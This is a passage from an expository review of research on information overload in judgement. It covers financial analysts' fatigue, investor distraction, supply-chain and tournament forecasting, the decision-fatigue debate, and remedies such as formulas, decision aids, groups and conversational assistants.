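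Based on the last figure, an analyst's second forecast of the day is 0.046 standard deviations less accurate than the first, and the fifth is 0.11 less accurate. If the standard deviation of analysts' errors for a firm is 5 cents, those losses are about a quarter of a cent and half a cent. The paper also describes the drop from the first forecast to the second as 18.5%, but that is a percentage of the score in the table, not an 18.5% rise in error.

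Even the comparison within a day is reliable only if the order of forecasts is unrelated to how accurate they would be without fatigue. An analyst might begin with the firms where they know something their rivals don't, then confirm old forecasts for the rest. Later forecasts would then be less accurate and more repetitive even without fatigue. Hirshleifer and colleagues say that they can't fully rule this out. But they found much the same results when they removed forecasts that followed an earnings announcement, and when they analysed morning and afternoon forecasts separately. They also found no sign that analysts covered their firms in the same order each day.

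Jiao (2022), in *Managing Decision Fatigue*, found that analysts tend to issue forecasts for firms that matter more to their careers, such as large firms with many institutional shareholders, before they have issued many others that day. Jiao interprets this as analysts managing their fatigue. If that's right, fatigue is real, but its measured effect includes the effect of leaving less important firms until last.

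Two other results weaken the fatigue explanation. Accuracy did not fall faster during earnings season, when analysts have the most to read, and it fell just as fast for experienced analysts as for beginners. Neither result rules out fatigue, since a heavy load could lower accuracy from the first forecast of the day without making it fall faster afterwards.

### Investors on crowded days

If analysts are short of attention, the investors who read their work probably are too. *Driven to Distraction* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2007; journal version 2009) tested this with American earnings announcements from 1995 to 2004. The number of announcements per day ranged from 20 or fewer on the quietest tenth of days to 290 or more on the busiest tenth.

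They sorted announcements by how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts and by how many other firms announced that day. The table shows how much the shares of firms with the best surprises outperformed those of firms with the worst, adjusted for firm size and type.

| | Fewest announcements | Most announcements |
|---|---|---|
| First two days | 7.07% | 5.67% |
| Next 60 trading days | 2.81% | 7.41% |

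On days crowded with earnings announcements, stock prices moved less at first and more later. This counts against the explanation that earnings announced on crowded days are simply less informative, because then the later movement should have been smaller too. With controls for firm size, number of analysts, day of the week and other factors, the immediate response was about 20% weaker on the most crowded days than on the quietest. Trading volume also responded less.

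Delay can't explain everything in the table. If investors had received the same news and only reacted later, the two columns should have about the same total, but the totals are roughly 10% and 13%. The later price movements are noisy and did not rise steadily from the quietest days to the busiest. Firms that announce on crowded days also tend to be larger.

Announcements from other industries distracted investors more than announcements from the same industry. Similarly, in the laboratory, people took longer to recover from interruptions that involved different data. An investor valuing a furniture maker may keep thinking about the furniture industry while reading news about a competitor, but not while reading news about a drug company.

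A share price combines the judgements of many people and may be the same whether individual investors weighed the news badly or never read it, so the study can't show which happened.

### Forecasters in supply chains

Companies that make or sell goods often start with a statistical forecast of demand, which staff then adjust using what they know about promotions, customers and competitors. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

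The difference in size suggests that people made large changes when they had strong information, such as news of a big order, and small changes in response to information that deserved no change. This fits the card experiments in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, but only partially, because researchers couldn't see what information led to each adjustment. The poor record of upward adjustments also suggests optimism or pressure from sales staff, which information load doesn't explain.

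In *Use and Misuse of Information in Supply Chain Forecasting of Promotion Effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019) ran two experiments designed to resemble real forecasting work, in which they controlled the information participants received. Participants forecast sales during promotions using a statistical forecast of normal sales, the average increase from past promotions, and further information of the kind that other departments in a company might supply. The further information distracted them from the average increase, and they misinterpreted some of it.

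Suppose a company normally sells 1,000 chairs and past promotions have raised sales by 40% on average. A forecaster who simply adds 40% predicts sales of 1,400 for the next promotion. One who also hears that the sales team is enthusiastic, that a rival has a new catalogue and that last month's promotion flopped may lower the forecast to 1,200. If those three reports have no predictive value, they have moved the forecast 200 chairs away from the best estimate.

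This is more like dilution and the neglect of starting odds than a shortage of capacity, because people can lose sight of an average even when they have few reports to read. It also shows that weak signals can mislead people even when the task is realistic and they have a relevant benchmark.

### Forecasters in tournaments

Evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments is more favourable to people who process a lot of information. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps, while less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first judgement or make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters also looked at more information. Unlike the handicappers in the horse-race study, these forecasters were following events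 that could still change.

Part of frequent updaters' advantage comes from how forecasts are scored. If a question stays open for six months and a forecaster's score averages their accuracy over the whole period, someone who revises when news arrives will beat someone who answers once. Frequent updaters were also more open-minded and knew more, so making a careless forecaster log in every day might do little good.

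The number of questions a forecaster takes on is even harder to interpret, because tournament forecasters largely choose it themselves. Suppose one forecaster answers 30 questions and revises each ten times, while another answers 100 and revises each three times, so both make about 300 revisions. If the first is more accurate, frequent updating may have helped, 100 questions may be too many to follow, or the first forecaster may have picked easier questions. To test the effect of load, organisers would need to randomly assign each forecaster 30 or 100 questions and compare scores on the questions both groups answered.

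### The dispute over decision fatigue

The best-known evidence that repeated decisions wear professionals down comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). The researchers studied 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges in Israel. The judges granted about 65% of requests just after a meal break. The rate fell to almost zero before the next break and returned to about 65% after it. The researchers suggested that tired judges default to refusing parole because it is easier.

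Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that the pattern doesn't distinguish tiredness from hunger or the strain of making decisions. It also doesn't directly measure accuracy. A judge who refuses more requests before lunch may be making more mistakes or fewer, depending on which prisoners would have reoffended.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took legal representation into account.

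Legal representation alone couldn't explain the fall in the approval rate from 65% to zero. Even if every case after a break had a lawyer and every case before a break had none, the rate would fall only from 35% to 15%. But other differences between early and late cases could add to this effect.

*The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed by simulation that sensible scheduling could account for part of the drop in favourable rulings before breaks. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. A judge who has six minutes left before lunch, and can roughly tell from the file how long a case will take, can fit in a likely refusal but would leave a likely approval until the afternoon. The last ruling before lunch would then always be a refusal, and approvals would be more common just after lunch, even though the judge's standards stayed the same.

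Many psychologists explained decision fatigue as "ego depletion", the idea that self-control and careful thought draw on a limited mental resource that runs down with use. But a large experiment across many laboratories, published by Hagger and colleagues in 2016, found no discernible depletion effect. Critics argued that its tasks weren't tiring enough, and Hagger and Chatzisarantis themselves still thought ego depletion was real.

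In *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (2025), Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues tested for decision fatigue in the judgements of healthcare professionals and found none. The dataset was large, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the result. This weakens the claim that repeated decisions generally wear professionals down, but it doesn't show that nobody tires. Healthcare staff may have routines that protect them, whereas a tired analyst can copy the consensus.

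The evidence from analysts is better than the evidence from judges because it includes a measure of accuracy and compares each analyst with rivals. But both kinds of evidence depend on the order of cases, which the professionals partly chose. A convincing test would assign the order at random, which an office that distributes incoming files by computer could do fairly easily.

### Where field and laboratory results differ

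Laboratory and field studies give mixed results on whether information load makes people's judgements diverge. In the accounting experiments that Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed, people agreed less as information load increased. Analysts likewise disagree more about firms with longer filings. Over the course of a day, however, analysts' forecasts move closer to the consensus. Analysts can see their rivals' forecasts, while participants in an experiment usually work alone. A tired analyst can therefore produce a respectable forecast by copying others, and the group's agreement is then based on less independent evidence than it appears to be.

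Experience generally improves accuracy in the accounting experiments. In the field, it seems to reduce the harm from heavy disclosure, but it doesn't slow the decline in accuracy over a day of forecasting. Perhaps experience helps people find what matters in a long document without giving them more stamina.

The analyst studies can't test the laboratory finding that confidence may rise faster than accuracy, because an earnings forecast is a single number with no statement of how sure the analyst is. Of the field data described here, only the tournament data regularly include forecasters' confidence, and those forecasters stayed fairly well calibrated.

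The clearest difference between the experiments and the field evidence is the size of the effect. Remembering eight digits cut students' multiplication accuracy by about 15 percentage points, whereas a shock to another industry made analysts' forecasts only 1.4% less accurate. The two scales aren't comparable, but the field effect is small. Holding digits in mind is a harsher and more constant burden than a crisis elsewhere in a portfolio, and professionals can cope in ways that experiments rule out, such as working late or asking a colleague.

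Analysts can also put off a forecast, as many of those with coinciding announcements did. Studies of accuracy include only the forecasts that analysts issued. If overloaded analysts skip the firms they have had no time to study, their remaining forecasts will look almost as accurate as usual, and the harm will fall on investors who wanted a forecast and didn't get one.

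## What helps people handle many signals

If people make errors because they have more to process than they can handle, giving them less to process should make them more accurate, and it should help most when the load is heaviest. A remedy that helps as much with two signals as with forty may still be useful, but it probably fixes a problem other than overload.

### Rating signals separately and combining them by formula

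One remedy is to split a judgement into two steps. A person rates each signal on its own, and a formula then combines the ratings, so the person never has to weigh more than one signal at a time.

Take the analyst's six signals about the furniture maker. The table gives invented estimates of their likelihood ratios.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Cash has fallen for three quarters | 4 |
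| Debt is high for the industry | 2 |
| A supplier complains of late payment | 2 |
| Orders are up | 1/3 |
| A rating agency has confirmed the firm's grade | 1/2 |
| Two colleagues disagree about the owner | 1 |

The ratios multiply to about 2.7. If 10% of such firms fail in a typical year, the odds of failure rise from 0.11 to 0.30, which is a 23% chance. If the supplier's complaint largely repeats the cash signal, and its ratio should be 1.2 instead of 2, the chance of failure falls to 15%.

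The ratings are rough guesses, but their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of the first five is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others. The final odds will then typically be off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 7.6 if all five errors went the same way. That still leaves a probability range of about 11% to 42%. The formula also doesn't correct a bias that runs through all the ratings. An analyst who underrates strong signals and overrates weak ones will get a wrong answer even if the formula adds them up correctly.

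Some evidence suggests that people can rate signals separately well enough for a formula to combine them. In Agranov and Reshidi's experiment, people's estimates after a single signal were mostly right, so a formula could have avoided most of the order effects that appeared when people combined the signals themselves. But they saw only two signals, so overload probably didn't cause their errors.

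In *Individual Versus Group Performance in Financial Decision Making*, Iselin (1987) asked people with administrative experience to predict whether each of six Australian land developers would fail. Four of the six survived, and people judged about four correctly, no better than if they had predicted survival every time. The six came from a sample of 39 firms, 12 of which failed. Libby, Trotman and Zimmer had fitted a formula to five financial ratios for this sample. It classified about 84% of the firms correctly when tested on cases left out of the fitting, compared with 69% for always predicting survival.

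The six firms may have been unusually hard to judge, and the formula had the advantage of being derived from similar firms with known outcomes. It also used measured ratios instead of people's ratings, so the result supports only the second step of the remedy.

Karelaia and Hogarth found no drop in people's consistency with more cues, so a formula's advantage in consistency doesn't clearly grow with load either. Formulas seem to help mainly because people combine signals unreliably, however many there are.

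### Decision aids

A decision aid tells people how to make a judgement but leaves the judgement to them. In *Decision-making in the capital budgeting context*, Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023) tested whether strict rules protect people from the effects of a heavier information load better than general advice does. They asked 136 master's students to approve or reject seven investment proposals, and analysed the responses of the 96 who took the task seriously and correctly answered two questions about their materials.

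Some students used a three-page manual with fixed thresholds, such as a maximum payback period (the time an investment takes to earn back its cost). Others received general principles for comparing proposals by value, payback period and risk. Within each group, some students saw short proposals and others saw the same proposals with irrelevant figures added.

The padding made the task feel more complex but did not reduce accuracy. The median student got all seven decisions right at both loads, so the manual could improve accuracy very little.

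The two aids led to different results on only one of the three budgets students had to allocate. In that task, the telecommunications division had €250,000, enough for only one of two proposals. The proposals were equal except that the better one had a shorter payback period. With the manual, 98% of students allocated the budget correctly, compared with 78% of those with general principles. The difference was statistically significant for padded proposals but not for short ones, as the overload account predicts. However, this was one result out of three, and a significant effect for padded proposals and a non-significant one for short proposals don't by themselves show that the two effects differ.

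Students with the manual were also more confident, which could be a problem when a manual is wrong. Hartmann and Weißenberger cite earlier studies in which checklists biased people's judgements or made them search for confirming evidence. Every student in their own experiment had some kind of aid, so the experiment didn't test whether either aid was better than none.

### Giving people less to read

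The most direct remedy is to remove information. *Accounting-Based Decision-Making under Information Overload* (Hartmann, 2020) reports an experiment in which 66 students ranked six companies as takeover targets. One group started with 4 performance indicators per company and the other with 14. Both groups then received six more indicators and ranked the companies again.

The group that started with 14 indicators was less accurate and less confident. It also paid less attention to the new indicators, even though both groups received six. A first report with many indicators may therefore reduce the attention people give to a later one. This is some of the better evidence for the overload account. However, people could work out the correct ranking from a scoring rule, so the extra figures may mostly have made the calculation longer, as in Iselin's structured task.

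Summaries reduce the number of figures without leaving out whole topics. In an experiment by Chervany and Dickson, people made better decisions with summarised data than with the detailed data behind it. But in the accounting studies that Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed, splitting the same data into finer detail usually had no significant effect on accuracy. Hartmann also notes that people generally took longer when they had more information, but not when the same data was split into finer detail. Perhaps people skim the extra detail, in which case a summary saves them little work.

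A summary can also hide the most useful signal. If a firm's cash was $10 million, $8 million, $6 million and $4 million in successive quarters, its average was $7 million, the same as for a firm that held $7 million throughout. An analyst who sees only the average can't tell which firm is running out of cash.

Graphs keep such patterns visible, but they don't reliably help under a heavy load. Hartmann and Weißenberger cite a study by Umanath and Vessey in which graphs improved bankruptcy predictions, and one by Chan in which graphs did not significantly improve decisions under overload. Blocher and colleagues found graphs preferable to tables when the load was low.

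### Why people receive too much

Managers often ask for more information than they need, but the people who write their reports may also have reasons to supply too much. *The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload* (Rötzel, 2024) models this mathematically. Economists use the term supplier-induced demand when a seller who knows more than the buyer, such as a doctor or lawyer, persuades the buyer to take more than necessary.

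In the model, a manager needs a report but doesn't know whether a small one would be enough. A colleague finds out during a briefing, then recommends a small or a large report. The colleague may gain more status or internal payment from a large one, but pays a penalty for padding, such as a damaged reputation. The manager can go to someone else, at the cost of another briefing. The first colleague will recommend the right size if:

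penalty for padding ≥ cost of large report − cost of small report − cost of briefing

Suppose a small report takes 2 hours, a large one 10 and a briefing 5, and that half of all questions need only a small report. The penalty, measured in hours, must be at least 3 for recommendations to be honest. If it is between 2 and 3, the manager does best to start with someone who writes only small reports and arrange a second briefing whenever a small report isn't enough. If it is below 2, seeking a second opinion takes more time than it saves, so the manager accepts a large report every time. That would no longer happen if briefings took 4 hours or less, because a second opinion would then be quick enough to be worthwhile.

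The model assumes that decisions get worse beyond some amount of information, so it isn't evidence that they do, and Rötzel calls for experiments to test it. But the model does suggest why a remedy that works in the laboratory might fail in a company, where a colleague who gains from writing long reports has little reason to adopt a shorter format.

### Working in groups

Groups can process more information than individuals, at least if members divide up the work. Stocks and Harrell's 1995 experiment seems to show this, because groups used more cues and became more accurate as the information load grew, while individuals did not.

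However, three people can be more accurate than one without discussing the case. If each is right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 72% of the time. Pooling also makes judgements more consistent. This may partly explain why Stocks and Harrell's groups appeared to use more cues, if the study counted cues by regression. A fairer test would compare groups that discuss a case with the pooled judgements of people who work alone.

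Iselin ran such a test with 360 people, using the bankruptcy task. The lighter load was five financial ratios for each of two years, and the heavier load added balance sheets and profit-and-loss statements. Everyone first judged the six firms alone. About a week later, two-thirds judged them again in groups of three. The rest worked alone again, and Iselin took majority votes among sets of three.

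| Comparison | Average correct out of six |
|---|---|
| Lighter load | 4.02 |
| Heavier load | 3.75 |
| First attempt | 3.81 |
| Second attempt | 3.97 |

The heavier load lowered accuracy, and discussion did not detectably reduce this effect. Groups with one expert and two novices did no better than the others, so the novices apparently didn't benefit from the expert. Both groups and individuals improved by about the same amount on the second attempt. This casts doubt on an earlier study by Trotman, in which groups did better than pooled individuals but judged cases their members had already seen. Majority votes did not raise average accuracy in Iselin's experiment either, probably because many people made the same mistakes.

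Teams can also have too much information. Simpson, Mullins and Sabherwal (2023), in *How Information Volume and Member Characteristics Affect Group Decision Making*, describe two studies of people running companies in a business simulation, one with 118 pairs of students and the other with 60 teams of working professionals. In both studies, performance first rose and then fell as the volume of information increased. The studies don't compare teams with individuals, so teams might still be able to handle more information than individuals before their performance declines.

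### Conversational assistants and dashboards

Software can search data for people and answer their questions in ordinary language. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a conventional dashboard of charts and filters. The chatbot used GPT-4o, a language model now well behind the best available. The 134 participants were managers in manufacturing and related industries, and each used one of the two tools to answer questions about the same simulated factory data. They did three tasks, each requiring more information than the last.

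| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Neither tool was reliably more accurate overall, but the chatbot's accuracy relative to the other tool fell significantly from the easiest task to the hardest. The chatbot saved time on the easiest task, but the time differences on the other two could be due to chance. Managers using the chatbot reported a lower mental workload on all three tasks, though the gap was less than half as large on the hardest task as on the easiest.

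If the chatbot worked by relieving overload, its advantage should have grown with the load, but dashboard users caught up. Figliè and colleagues suggest that this is because a dashboard keeps many figures in view, while chatbot users have to remember and compare earlier answers. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so learning where to find things may also have helped dashboard users.

Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that summarised people's own notes. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, stopped when they wished, and chose the better option. Some had no assistant, some got summaries of the main points, and others got summaries that kept the details. Quan and Chin ran a preliminary study with 54 people, then a main study with another 54, who lost points for each fact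 they uncovered.

In the main study, the assistant raised accuracy by an estimated 18 percentage points on average. The gain was largest when important and unimportant facts came in random order, especially with summaries of the main points. People using these summaries were also more confident than people using detailed ones. When the order was random, people with the assistant spent longer on each fact than people without it.

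The random order made it harder to know when to stop, but it didn't make more facts available, so the result doesn't show that the assistant relieved overload. People with the assistant also uncovered about nine more facts on average. They may have chosen better because they had more evidence, or because writing notes made them think about it. A study could measure how much the summaries contribute by giving everyone the same facts and a place to write notes, but giving summaries to only half the people.
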